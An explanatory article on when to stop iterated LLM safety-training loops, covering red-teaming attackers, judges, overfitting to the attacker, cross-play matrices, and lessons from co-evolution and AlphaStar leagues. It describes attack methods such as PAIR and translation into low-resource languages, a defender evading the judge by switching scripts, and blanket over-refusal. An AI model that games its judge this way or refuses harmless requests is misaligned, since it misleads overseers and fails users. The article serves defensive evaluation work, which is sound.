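# When to stop a safety-training loop: detecting plateaus, overfitting and regression

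## The safety-training loop and the ways it can look finished

A safety-training loop is a method of making an AI model safer in repeated rounds. In each round, a person or program searches for inputs that make the model misbehave, and developers then train the model to handle them properly. Developers use these loops mainly on language models. Some teach a model to keep refusing dangerous requests when a user rewords them to get past its refusals (jailbreaking). Others teach AI agents, which are models that act through software tools, to ignore hostile instructions planted in the documents they read (prompt injection). *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) credits Ethan Perez and colleagues with introducing the idea of training one language model to attack another in 2022. By 2024, a system called MART was alternating between automatically attacking a model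 and retraining it, according to *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026).

The metrics a safety-training loop produces are a poor guide to when to stop it. They level off when the model has become safe, but they can also level off for several other reasons.

### One round, step by step

A safety-training loop has three parts. The attacker is the model, program or person that searches for inputs that make the defender fail. The defender is the model being made safer, or sometimes a guardrail, which is a separate model that screens what the main model does. The judge is the model or rule that decides whether a response counts as a failure. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful.

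*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) describes a round in more detail than most. The attacker, a language model with 14 billion parameters, wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests, or 1,536 attacks. A smaller model, the defender, answered them, and a classifier from the safety benchmark HarmBench judged the answers. Training rewarded the attacker for successful attacks, and the updated attacker then repeated the process before the defender was trained. The defender's training used up to 64 successful attacks to push it towards a short refusal and away from the harmful answer it had given, and up to 32 harmless requests to push it towards answering. Tava saved and tested a version of the attacker after each attacker update. Three separate runs went through 12 such rounds.

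Other loops use different components. In *CoDeL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026), the attacker is a search program that keeps a tree of attack ideas and concentrates its search on the branches that still work. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker and the guardrail each a library of written rules, and trains them by revising those rules while leaving every model's weights unchanged.

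An in-loop score, such as the attack success rate within a round, is any measure computed with the attacker, judge or test items that training also uses. Two kinds of test fall outside the loop. A held-out attack is a method or test item that the developers never used in training or in choosing between versions. A fresh attacker is newly trained against the finished, frozen defender, and is usually the harder test because it can adapt to that defender.

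### Has it stopped changing, and is it good enough?

A plateau is a stretch of rounds in which a score stops improving, whatever the cause. A convergence check detects plateaus by testing whether anything is still changing. A stopping rule instead determines whether the defender is good enough, or whether another round is no longer worth running. A defender can level off at an unacceptable failure rate, or pass the required mark while it is still improving quickly.

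In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi and colleagues trained a defender for three rounds and tested each version against five held-out attack methods, using a score from 0 to 1 for how specific and convincing a harmful answer is. The average fell from 0.479 for the original model to 0.272, 0.162 and 0.115. They read the shrinking gains as "the characteristic signature of a converging adversarial game". Three rounds are weak evidence of that, and even if the loop was converging, the remaining risk may not be tolerable. After the third round, PAIR, an attack method that rewrites its prompts in response to refusals, still scored 0.278 on one of the two sets of requests. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the model is for. The loop's own attacker got past the defender's refusals more often each round (51%, 62%, then 76%), although the answers it obtained became less convincing. A developer who watched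 only that rate would have thought the defender was getting worse.

In practice, budgets and round counts end most loops. Man and colleagues ran four rounds, and Yang and colleagues ran ten. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained "until convergence", about 500 steps, but trained every variant in their comparison of components for a fixed 300 steps. Tava wrote stopping conditions in advance to catch a broken run: too many invalid attacks, a collapse in the attacker's success, or nothing left for the attacker to learn from. None was met. The runs ended after round 12 because of cost and the results up to that point, and Tava warns that stopping this way can make the reported statistics too optimistic.

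### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a team runs three rounds, and the in-loop attack success rate falls from 40% to 12% to 3%. The team had agreed to stop below 5%, and the rate has little room left to fall, so the team stops. When it then freezes the defender and trains a fresh attacker against it, the fresh attacker succeeds 60% of the time.

The 3% is accurate, but it only measures how often this attacker beats this defender. The 60% does not by itself show that the training was wasted. To find out whether the training helped, the team also needs to train a fresh attacker against the original model, a step that is easy to forget. If that attacker succeeds 95% of the time, the three rounds made the model more resistant to new attackers. If it succeeds 60% of the time, the rounds only protected the model from one opponent. This is overfitting to the attacker, which means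 improving against the attacker used in training without improving against others.

Published results resemble the invented ones. When Yang and colleagues limited their attacker to a published set of attacks, its success rate fell from 40.4% to 4.5% within three rounds and eventually to zero. In the final evaluation, the defender trained that way still let through 9.7% of attacks, compared with 4.2% for one trained against a changing attacker. Markasserithodi and colleagues trained a defender on PAIR attacks alone, and PAIR's score fell by as much as 87%. The scores of three other methods fell by 26% at most, and one did not fall at all on one set of requests. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports that a guard that had reduced a fixed attack's success to nearly zero failed in roughly one episode in three once the attacker could adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues,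 2025) examined 12 published defences, most of which had first been reported with near-zero attack success. Against the majority of the 12, stronger attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time. Several of these defences were filters or added instructions rather than products of a loop, so the result is better evidence against fixed tests than against loops.

### Five explanations for a flat curve

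When in-loop attack success goes flat, the defender may be robust. It is also possible that the attacker is stuck, the defender is satisfying the judge without being safe, the defender is refusing everything, or the two sides are cycling. In cycling, they abandon and rediscover the same strategies, so each version beats the last without overall progress. These cases can look identical on the in-loop curve, and other tests are needed to distinguish them.

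| Explanation | Fresh attacker | Attackers saved from earlier rounds | People rereading answers judged safe | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The defender is robust | fails | fail | find no harm | defender answers |
| The attacker is stuck | succeeds | fail | find no harm | defender answers |
| The two are cycling | usually succeeds | some succeed again | find no harm | defender answers |
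| The judge is being satisfied | seems to fail, on the same judge | seem to fail | find harm | defender answers |
| The defender refuses everything | fails | fail | find no harm | defender refuses |

The rows are pure cases, and a real loop can fit two of them at once.

Robustness is the one explanation that no test can establish. A test would have to measure exploitability, which is how much the best possible opponent could gain against the defender, and nobody has that opponent. As Nasr and colleagues put it, an evaluation can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken". A fresh attacker's failure is stronger evidence of robustness when more effort went into training that attacker.

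Attackers often get stuck. In *Peer Pressure*, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained models to hide and to find security flaws in code. They report that a single attacker paired with a single defender collapses onto one strategy, after which both stop learning, even though the defender's training reward keeps rising. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that if both sides start untrained, the defender dominates, since deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing new ones. In Tava's runs, the success rate of first attempts against the original defender rose from 4% or less to between 58% and 85%, even as the variety of the attacks, measured by how far apart their meanings lay, shrank by 37% to 39%. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reports that attacks resembling earlier successful ones succeeded about 13 percentage points more often than the rest,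 which may help explain the narrowing. Updating the defender barely reduced that advantage.

One test that takes little compute is to freeze the defender and keep training the loop's attacker. When Yang and colleagues did this, the attack success rate rose from 27.3% to 66.2%, which showed that their attacker could still learn. A flat rate would have been ambiguous, because an attacker that has permanently narrowed its range of attacks can also stop improving against a defender with many weaknesses. Testing the defender with a fresh attacker helps address this ambiguity.

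Detecting cycling requires tests against earlier opponents, because a flat curve against the current opponent may also hide progress. In Pahwa and colleagues' experiment, the attacker evaded the current defender about 14% of the time, with no clear trend. Yet its evasion of the original defender rose from 19% to 37%, and the defender's accuracy against the original attacker rose from 62% to 89%. Both sides were improving at much the same pace. If they had been cycling, the newest defender would have lost again to attackers from some earlier round. Man and colleagues keep every saved version in play because training against only the latest opponent can reopen old weaknesses. *RvB* (2026) reports that the fourth-round version of a guardrail did better against the first round's attacks than its predecessors had. Testing every saved attacker against every saved defender gives a cross-play matrix,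 which also reveals cycles that begin and end between the first round and the last.

Regression, getting worse at something the model did better in an earlier round, can happen without a cycle. In *CHASE*, translating harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong scored 0.040 against the original model on one set of requests, 0.115 after the first round and 0.104 after the third. The regression is small in absolute terms, but replaying saved attackers would probably have missed it, because the loop's attacker reframed requests rather than translating them. Detecting it required running a held-out test on both the original model and the trained ones.

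Bullwinkel and colleagues had to add a rule to stop their defender from evading the judge by changing language. The defender got no reward when more than 30% of the letters in its answer to an English request came from a non-Latin script. Subtler ways of evading a judge are harder to anticipate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automatic judges, including the HarmBench classifier that Tava used, with 6,642 human labels on responses to attacks and found them, on average, little better than chance. The study's strongest evidence is that some attacks score well because the judge mistakes harmless answers for harmful ones. Its evidence is weaker on the opposite error, which benefits the defender, because the annotators read only responses that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. When a loop looks finished, people have to reread a sample of the answers the judge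 passed, since those matter most.

### Why usefulness belongs beside safety

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. Man and colleagues therefore score each version of their guardrail on a separate stream of harmless tasks, because without it "rejecting everything would appear optimal". Real defences come close to that extreme. In one of Yang and colleagues' comparisons, the TSGuard guardrail held attack success to 3.4%, but the agent it protected completed none of its users' tasks while under attack. With no attacker present, the agent completed 18% of tasks, compared with 73% without the guardrail.

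Over-refusal, where a model looks safer but is less useful because it refuses harmless requests, also appears in milder forms. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that safety training raised two models' defence success above 90%, but their refusal rates on harmless prompts that looked toxic also rose above 20%. The over-refusal appeared early in training, so a check only in the last round would catch it late. Usefulness and safety do not always trade off, though. When Yang and colleagues removed the reward for progress on the user's task, task completion under attack fell from 83% to 49%, and attack success rose from 4.2% to 11.9%.

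The choice of harmless requests matters as much as including them. The first-round *CHASE* defender refused none of 100 ordinary instructions, but it complied with only 44.4% of the prompts in XSTest, a set of safe prompts written to resemble unsafe ones. It complied with 8% of those whose safe context was a game or a story. Its attacker had mostly used fictional framings, and the defender had learned to refuse these framings as well as harmful content.

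## Measuring progress when both sides change: co-evolution research since 1995

Testing a model against earlier opponents, which exposes cycling, comes from research on competitive co-evolution, in which two populations of programs evolve against each other. Each program earns a score, called its fitness, by playing against members of the other population. Slightly altered copies of the best scorers then replace weaker programs. Many experiments use simulated robots, with predators chasing prey. Neither population faces a fixed test, because its opponents are also changing. Safety-training loops have the same structure and therefore the same measurement problem, which co-evolution researchers were already working on in 1995.

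### The Red Queen effect

In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen found that a group of species is about as likely to die out after a long existence as after a short one. His explanation, as Miconi recounts in *The Road to Everywhere* (2007), was that a species has to keep changing just to survive, because its competitors, predators and prey keep adapting too. This is called the Red Queen effect, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

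In a co-evolution experiment, the Red Queen effect makes scores against current opponents hard to interpret. Both sides can improve while the score stays flat, as happened in Pahwa and colleagues' experiment. When a side's score rises, it may have improved, or its opponents may have got worse.

Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, report a case in which predators improved even though their scores fell. They evolved predators and prey for 150,000 generations and scored each predator from 0 to 1, with higher scores for faster captures. The predators' scores against prey of their own generation fell over the run, ending at about 0.25. The final predators scored about 0.6 against prey saved from generation 10,000, so the prey had become harder to catch. The predators had also improved, since predators from generation 80,000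 did significantly better against the final prey than predators from generation 30,000 and earlier.

### Testing against past and future opponents

Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed a way around the problem in 1995. In a simulation, unlike in nature, researchers can make an animal's descendants fight its contemporaries. Cliff and Miller saved the best individual of each generation and, after the run, tested it against the best opponent of its own generation and of every earlier one. They plotted the results as a triangle of shaded cells, called a CIAO plot ("current individual versus ancestral opponents"). If a population is steadily improving, its newest members should beat old opponents easily and recent ones narrowly, so the shading should change gradually across the plot.

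*Co-evolving predator and prey robots* (Nolfi and Floreano, 1998) describes an extension, the master tournament, which also tests each individual against opponents from later generations. This fills in the other half of the square and produces a cross-play matrix. The added half shows how an individual copes with opponents that did not exist when it evolved, and helps researchers pick the best individual of the whole run, which may not come from the last generation.

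Nolfi and Floreano used the method on two populations of 100 robots, predators and prey, which they evolved for 100 generations in each of ten runs. The robots' scores against opponents from all generations, averaged over the runs, did not rise. In the best run, periods of improvement ended in sudden drops, and late robots did not reliably beat much earlier opponents. In every run, the predators kept abandoning and rediscovering the same two classes of strategy.

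### How to read a cross-play matrix

Suppose a team builds a cross-play matrix of attack success rates after four rounds of a safety-training loop. The diagonal holds the in-loop scores, which pair each attacker with the defender that has just trained against it. In all three invented examples below, the diagonal is flat at 30%.

In the first example, both sides make steady progress:

| | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 | Defender 4 |
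|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 30% | 15% | 8% | 4% |
| Attacker 2 | 50% | 30% | 15% | 8% |
| Attacker 3 | 65% | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| Attacker 4 | 75% | 65% | 50% | 30% |

Attack success falls along each row as the defenders get newer and rises down each column as the attackers get newer. If the attacker had stopped improving after round 2, the last three rows would be nearly identical.

In the second example, the defender forgets:

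| | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 | Defender 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 30% | 15% | 8% | 55% |
| Attacker 2 | 50% | 30% | 15% | 40% |
| Attacker 3 | 65% | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| Attacker 4 | 75% | 65% | 50% | 30% |

Only the last column has changed much. Defender 4 copes with recent attackers, but attacker 1, which had almost stopped succeeding, now gets through more often than it did at the start. Averaged over the four attackers, defender 3 lets through 26% of attempts and defender 4 lets through 35%. On this evidence, the team should keep defender 3 or repair defender 4.

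In the third example, the two sides are cycling:

| | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 | Defender 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 30% | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| Attacker 2 | 70% | 30% | 70% | 30% |
| Attacker 3 | 30% | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| Attacker 4 | 70% | 30% | 70% | 30% |

Attacker 2 gets past defender 1 with a new trick. Defender 2 learns to stop that trick but forgets how to stop the old one, so attacker 3 uses the old one again. Each round of defender training appears to work because it cuts the current attacker's success rate from 70% to 30%, yet defender 4 is no better than defender 2. A team that replayed only attacker 1 after round 3 would measure a 30% success rate, the same as in round 1, and could miss the cycle.

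Cycles through more strategies would appear as stripes parallel to the diagonal, and Cliff and Miller expected to see such stripes. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, looked at 22 published plots and found none with regular stripes. Eight showed progress, four showed none, and ten had an irregular patchwork of lines and rectangles, which they call tartan. Some researchers had taken tartan plots as evidence of cycling. Cartlidge and Bullock evolved players of rock-paper-scissors, a game in which cycling is easy to provoke, and found that irregular cycles do produce tartan. Random drift, in which strategies change without any pattern, also produces it. To tell cycling from drift, they recommend looking at what the players do as well as who wins, for example by marking each generation in which a population's best player strongly favours rock. In a safety-training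 loop, the equivalent would be to label the attacks by type and see whether the same types return.

Testing every pairing also takes a lot of computation, since the number of pairings grows with the square of the number of saved versions. In *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, Miconi and Channon evolved block-shaped creatures that competed for control of a cube. They tested only every tenth generation's champions from a 500-generation run, which cut the number of contests to a hundredth and still showed long-term trends. In one run, a population produced a champion that could beat every sampled opponent, past and future. A creature that did slightly better against the current opponent replaced it, and the other population soon evolved a way to beat the replacement.

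Stanley and Miikkulainen's dominance tournament, from 2002, needs even less computation. It keeps a short list of dominant strategies, and a new champion joins the list only if it beats every strategy already on it. *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2011) applies the method to robot duels, where comparing two robots took 288 games. A growing list is good evidence against simple cycling. But a dominant strategy can still lose to older strategies that never made the list, so the method can miss forgetting that a full matrix would reveal. Researchers have since built full matrices for other contests, including those between Go programs and the attackers trained to beat them.

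### Local, historical and global progress

Miconi argued that much of the confusion in this field came from using the word "progress" for three different things. All three require new individuals to do better than their ancestors against the same opponents, but they differ in which opponents are used.

Local progress is improvement against current opponents. Researchers test for it by running new individuals and their recent ancestors against those opponents. Historical progress is improvement against all the opponents that have appeared so far in the run, and researchers test for it by replaying saved opponents. Global progress is improvement against all possible opponents, including those the run never produced. Nobody can test that directly, but researchers can estimate it using opponents from independent runs with different starting points.

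Natural selection directly produces only local progress. Local progress does not guarantee historical progress, as the cycling example shows, and historical progress does not guarantee global progress. Testing an individual against opponents from later in the same run can give a hint of global progress, because the individual has never met them. But these opponents come from the same contest, and Miconi and Channon compare relying on a single run to confusing a training set with a test set.

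In one run, several champion creatures had beaten every opponent sampled from that run. When Miconi and Channon added the champions of a second run to the opponents, two of these creatures beat almost all of the 150 they faced, while others with perfect records did much worse. One population with no perfect record in its own run did better overall than a population that had several.

A team running a safety-training loop could copy this test by running the loop twice and swapping the attackers. If the team has already done several runs, as Tava did, this takes less compute than training a fresh attacker against each finished defender. But it is a weaker test, because the swapped attackers have not adapted to the defender they face. If both runs start from the same language model, their attackers may also share tendencies that robots evolved from random starting points would not.

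### The hall of fame

Man and colleagues' practice of continuing to use every saved version has a precedent in co-evolution research. In 1997 Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew introduced the hall of fame, an archive of the best individual from every generation. New individuals must compete against archived opponents as well as current ones.

The hall of fame makes historical progress much more likely, because selection then depends partly on beating old opponents. Nolfi and Floreano found that it reduced cycling in their robots. In one of their experiments, however, robots evolved without it tended to outperform robots evolved with it. The hall-of-fame robots were better at beating their own ancestors but worse at beating unfamiliar opponents.

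Miconi calls the likely cause "ossification". After 100 generations, the newest champion is only one opponent in a hundred, so each addition changes the test less than the one before. Simione and Nolfi add that the archive tends to hold few really different opponents, and that the evolving robots overfit to them. Nolfi and Floreano's simpler method already tested each robot against the best opponents of the previous ten generations, so the comparison was between a short archive and a complete one, and the result is not a case against archives in general.

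The finding also affects how to read a cross-play matrix. Once a team trains its defender against all the saved attackers, good results against them are in-loop scores. If the matrix shows no forgetting, the training worked against those attackers. The team can learn about global progress only by testing the defender against opponents from another source.

### Disengagement

Both sides can also stop learning when one wins too completely, which researchers call disengagement or loss of gradient. If every predator catches every prey and the score records only wins and losses, all the predators have perfect scores and all the prey have zero. Selection then cannot favor the better predators or the prey that came closer to escaping, so both populations drift at random.

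In *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm*, Miconi and Channon report severe disengagement with a method that removed any creature after a fixed number of defeats. One population would find a moderately effective technique while the other was still at an early stage. The technique spread until that population won every contest, which left the losing population with nothing to guide its evolution. They solved the problem by comparing two members of the same population against the same opponent and measuring how badly each lost. Other researchers have rewarded opponents for separating strong individuals from weak ones, or set aside tests that were too hard and brought them back later.

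In a safety-training loop, disengagement would appear as an attack success rate stuck near 0% or 100%. A judge that scores attacks on a scale can keep the attacker learning, provided it gives different scores to different failed attacks. If it gives every refusal a zero, the attacker is no better off than with a pass/fail verdict.

### The 2025 comparison of four methods

Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025), in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (*Frontiers in Robotics and AI*, January 2025), compared four ways of choosing opponents. Simulated predators chased slightly faster prey around a walled arena three metres square. The sooner a predator made contact, the higher it scored, and the prey's score was one minus the predator's. Nolfi and Pagliuca ran each method ten times, with 75 billion simulation steps per run.

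To compare the methods, they took the best predator and the best prey from each of the 40 runs and tested all 40 predators against all 40 prey. The table gives the average scores.

| Method | Opponents during training | Predators | Prey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | Random draws from a hall of fame | 0.282 | 0.511 |
| Maxsolve* | An archive of limited size, from which weaker robots are removed | 0.335 | 0.552 |
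| Archive* | One archive filled by ten separate populations | 0.415 | 0.613 |
| Generalist | A sample of current opponents, with the full set used to check the results | 0.572 | 0.720 |

The Generalist robots significantly outperformed those from the other three methods. Maxsolve* and Archive did not differ significantly. Archive* significantly outperformed Archive, which suggests that variety among the saved opponents matters. Archive*'s use of several populations resembles the leagues of opponents in later game-playing systems.

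Nolfi and Pagliuca also divided each run into ten phases and built a cross-play matrix from them. All four methods produced historical progress overall and signs of global progress, so archives did work given enough time. With the three archive methods, however, the robots sometimes got worse from one phase to the next, though they got better more often. Only the Generalist robots improved in every phase. If a population improves steadily, its final robots should do better the older their opponents are. For the final Archive and Maxsolve* robots, this held consistently over only the previous four phases. For Archive* it held over three phases for predators and five for prey, and for the Generalist robots it held over all ten.

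The Generalist method works by identifying robots that improve against some opponents but get worse against others. It keeps 80 predators and 80 prey. Every 20 generations it copies ten randomly chosen robots and trains the copies against a subset of the opponents. It then tests the copies against all 80 opponents, including those left out of training. A copy replaces one of the worst robots only if it outperforms that robot against the full set. The extra tests counted towards the budget, so the method's better results did not come from using more computation.

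An earlier experiment supports this explanation. Simione and Nolfi compared the original version of the method with ordinary co-evolution, in which every robot trained against all 80 opponents and none were held back for checking. Over five runs, ordinary co-evolution showed no historical or global progress. A simplified Generalist method, which kept the check but did less to choose varied opponents, still produced both kinds of progress, although its final robots were weaker than the full version's.

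The Generalist method repeatedly uses its checking opponents to choose between robots, so the robots can overfit to them too. These opponents are therefore not held-out tests for a stopping decision. The independent evidence for the method is the test against champions from other runs, but it comes from a single kind of contest, and Nolfi helped devise the winning method.

Even the Generalist champions had weaknesses. One predator was effective against most prey, but a prey that moved back and forth could make it spin harmlessly on the spot. Nolfi and Pagliuca aimed to maximise average performance, which falls by at most 0.025 when an agent loses completely to one opponent in 40. Exploitability, however, depends only on the opponent that does best against the agent. A defender can therefore make global progress, as measured by average performance, and still have a flaw that an attacker can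 use repeatedly after finding it.

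## Population-based training and leagues of opponents, 2017 to 2019

Between 2017 and 2019, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained populations of neural networks far larger than the robot controllers in the co-evolution experiments. Population-based training runs many copies of a model in parallel and repeatedly replaces the weaker ones. AlphaStar, which learned to play the video game StarCraft II, trained against a league of opponents, some of which were trained only to find its weaknesses. Both systems repeatedly had to choose, based on noisy scores, which models to keep training and which to abandon.

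### How population-based training works

A neural network learns by adjusting its weights, but people usually choose the settings that govern the learning. One is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. The best value can change during training, so Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, proposed an algorithm that tunes the settings while the models learn:

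1. Start a population of models (10 to 80 in their experiments), each with its own weights and randomly chosen settings.
2. Train all the models in parallel.
3. Evaluate each model at intervals on the measure that matters, such as its average score in a game.
4. Rank the models. Any model in the bottom 20% discards its weights and settings and copies those of a random model in the top 20%.
5. Multiply each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2, chosen at random, and resume training.
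6. When training ends, return the model with the highest score.

Population-based training has no stopping rule of its own, and the experiments ran for a fixed number of steps. On 15 tasks in a simulated 3D world, agents trained with it averaged 106% of human performance, compared with 93% for the same number of models that kept their randomly chosen settings throughout.

### The inflated winner

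Every score reflects both ability and luck, and the highest of many scores probably reflects good luck. In an invented example, a team has 20 versions of a defender, and attacks succeed against each exactly 10% of the time. The team tests each version on its own random sample of 100 attacks and plans to stop as soon as a version lets through five or fewer.

| Versions tested | Chance that at least one passes | Lowest attack success rate, on average |
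|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 10% |
| 20 | 69% | 4.8% |
| 200 (20 in each of ten rounds) | almost 100% | 2.8% |

If the team tests the winner on 100 new attacks, it should expect about 10 to succeed. Larger tests shrink the problem, but with 1,000 attacks per version, the lowest of 20 results would still average about 8%. When the versions really differ, the winner is probably better than most, but its winning score still tends to make it look safer than it is. The same happens when a team saves a defender after every round and releases the one with the lowest attack success rate.

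To avoid inflated scores, a team can choose a model with one test and report its result on another, although the second test also becomes less reliable if the team keeps reusing it. Jaderberg and colleagues used separate tests in this way. In machine translation, their method gained 0.52 points on the sentences used to choose between models and 0.35 on separate ones. In image generation, the model they chose using a different score reached 6.89 on the score they reported, while the highest value that any model reached at any time was 7.02. Neither gap can be attributed to inflation alone, because the translation sets may differ in difficulty and the image model that scored 7.02 may really have been slightly better.

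Another, more cautious copying rule had a model compare itself with one randomly chosen rival and copy it only if the rival's lead over the last ten games was statistically significant. This makes a model less likely to be copied because of a lucky run.

### Quick gains and uniform populations

Jaderberg and colleagues call their algorithm greedy because it selects whichever models currently score best. Cutting the learning rate usually improves a model's score at once but makes it less likely to find a better solution later. Models that keep a high learning rate score lower at the next comparison, and the algorithm replaces them.

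Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, compared population-based training with random search on five simulated robots. Population-based training selected among 32 agents every million steps, while in random search 32 agents kept their initial settings and never copied each other. On a two-legged walking task, population-based training led after 50 million steps, with 3,822 points to 3,309. After a billion steps it had reached 3,870, while random search had reached 7,005. The long plateau on this task therefore came from the selection process, since much higher scores were possible. Random search finished ahead on four of the five tasks.

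Besides bad settings, repeated copying could hold a population back by leaving it too uniform to find anything new. When Doulazmi and colleagues fixed the settings and let agents copy only weights, the population could still fall behind agents that trained independently. Jaderberg and colleagues had already traced the ancestry of two populations and found that every final model in each descended from a single initial model. They also found that populations of ten or fewer gave more erratic and sometimes worse results, while 20 to 40 were enough for consistent gains.

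Both problems could arise in a safety-training loop. Blanket refusal cuts attack success immediately, so a team that selects among defenders every few updates would probably favour those that refuse everything over those learning finer distinctions. Twenty attackers copied from one ancestor may share its blind spots, and if they do, the failure of all 20 is little better evidence than the failure of one.

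Doulazmi and colleagues' solution was to split the population into four groups, which select agents every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps respectively. If an agent from a slower group overtakes one from a faster group, the faster group's selection has probably been greedy, and the algorithm replaces the overtaken agent with a copy of the one that overtook it. This version reached 9,545 on the walking task.

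Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025), in *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts*, treat a plateau as a reason to restart. Their algorithm smooths the history of best scores and restarts if the smoothed score fails to rise for several checks in a row. It also restarts if the score has risen by less than one standard deviation over a set number of checks, which catches runs that are improving very slowly. The standard deviation is calculated from the whole run, so the rule can be applied without knowing in advance what a good score is. After a restart, half the models get new random weights, the rest get a shrunken and noisy version of the best old ones, and the time between selections doubles. Performance fell when Chebykin and colleagues replaced this rule with an older one that relied partly on a fixed time limit. For a safety-training loop, their approach suggests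 restarting the attacker when the curve flattens, and considering stopping only if the restart finds nothing.

### Judging models by how fast they improve

Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, tried to correct the greediness with a method called FIRE PBT, which divides the population into groups. Models in one group compete on current performance, as before. In the other groups, a model's rank depends on how quickly its weights improve when a separate process, called an evaluator, trains them with the settings of the next group down.

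A weak model has more room to improve, so comparing raw rates of improvement would favour it. FIRE PBT therefore lines up two training curves at the point where each reached the same performance and compares the best score each reaches afterwards. The method assumes that, of two models with similar performance and settings, the one improving faster will end up better.

The evaluators have an explicit stopping rule. Each one compares its training curve with a target model's and calculates a p-value, which is low when the evaluator is consistently ahead. In the image-recognition experiments, an evaluator whose curve overlapped its target's stopped if the p-value was above 0.68 after 2,400 steps, above 0.34 after 4,800, or above 0.01 after 7,200. If the evaluator was clearly ahead, the target copied its weights. Neighbouring points on a training curve are not independent, so these p-values are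 not true error rates. But the rule gives evaluators that improve slowly at first more time before it requires strong evidence, which a single fixed threshold would not do.

Dalibard and Jaderberg trained new image-recognition models from scratch with the learning-rate schedules that each method found. Ordinary population-based training's schedules gave 71.7% accuracy, FIRE PBT's gave 76.5%, and one that experts tuned by hand gave 76.6%. However, FIRE PBT needs large populations. When Chebykin and colleagues compared several variants with populations of eight, it came last, probably because its groups were too small. Doulazmi and colleagues also consider its main assumption strong. The assumption looks especially risky in a safety-training loop, where a defender that improves quickly against the training attacker may simply be overfitting to it, so a team would have to measure the rate of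 improvement on held-out attacks.

### The AlphaStar league

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's bases. Each player chooses one of three races, which have different units and buildings. No strategy beats all others, so an agent that trains only against its current self can cycle through the same strategies. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) addressed this with a league. Like a hall of fame, the league contained frozen copies of earlier agents, but it also included agents with different roles.

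The three main agents, one for each race, were trained to beat every other player. They spent 35% of their games on self-play and 50% on saved players from the whole league. The remaining 15% went to earlier main agents that they could no longer beat and to old exploiters, or to more self-play if there were none. The system chose among saved players by weighting each one by (1 − *x*)^*p*, where *x* is the agent's chance of winning and *p* controls how strongly the choice favours hard opponents. If *p* is 2, an opponent that the agent beats half the time gets a weight of 0.25 and one that it beats 90% of the time gets 0.01, so the agent meets the harder opponent 25 times as often. This pushes the agent to improve its worst match-ups as well as its average.

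The other nine agents were exploiters. They were meant to expose the main agents' flaws and did not need to do well against every opponent (DeepMind, 2019). All 12 agents started from models trained to imitate human games.

| Agent | Opponents | When the system saves a frozen copy | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent (3) | Main agents and saved players | Every 2 billion steps | Training continues, with no resets |
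| Main exploiter (3) | Main agents, current and past | When it beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | It resets to its starting weights |
| League exploiter (6) | Saved players from the whole league | When it beats all players in the league in more than 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | It has a 25% chance of resetting |

The exploiters' limits work as stopping rules for a search. An exploiter that passes 70% has found a real weakness, and the league keeps it so that the main agents can train against it, while one that runs out of steps first has not found a big enough weakness. In either case, a reset starts the next search afresh instead of refining the last idea. A main exploiter is therefore close to a fresh attacker, except that the main agents keep changing while it trains. A safety team that copied these rules could record how often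 its attackers reached the success threshold and how often they timed out. More frequent time-outs would suggest a stronger defender, provided the attackers were good enough.

In 2023, *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* reported that exploiters with specific goals were much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's exploiters, which had no such goals. Some of AlphaStar's exploiters may therefore have timed out because they searched poorly.

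The main agents had no equivalent stopping rule. They trained for 44 days, during which the league grew to almost 900 players. Vinyals and colleagues found several signs of progress. The main exploiters became less successful over time, and the main agents beat a growing share of 17 held-out opponents, each trained to follow a particular strategy. The researchers also calculated which mixture of saved players would be hardest to exploit. It consisted mostly of recent players, which is evidence against cycling.

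### What the exploiters added

To find out which parts of the league mattered, Vinyals and colleagues trained smaller versions of it on one map with one race. They measured the main agents' strength in Elo, a rating based on wins and losses, and how well each league would do against the others if every league fielded its least exploitable mixture of players.

| League | Main agents' Elo | Whole league's performance |
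|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With both kinds of exploiter | 1,824 | 62% |

Exploiters improved both measures, but the improvement was much larger for whole leagues. The Elo comparison somewhat favours the leagues with exploiters, because the test opponents included 20 league exploiters from the full-scale run.

Another comparison used only main agents and varied how they chose opponents. Pure self-play earned an Elo of 1,519, almost as high as the 1,540 for a mixture of self-play and games against saved players. These ratings barely reflected the self-play agent's forgetting. Its win rate against whichever earlier version gave it the most trouble averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the mixture.

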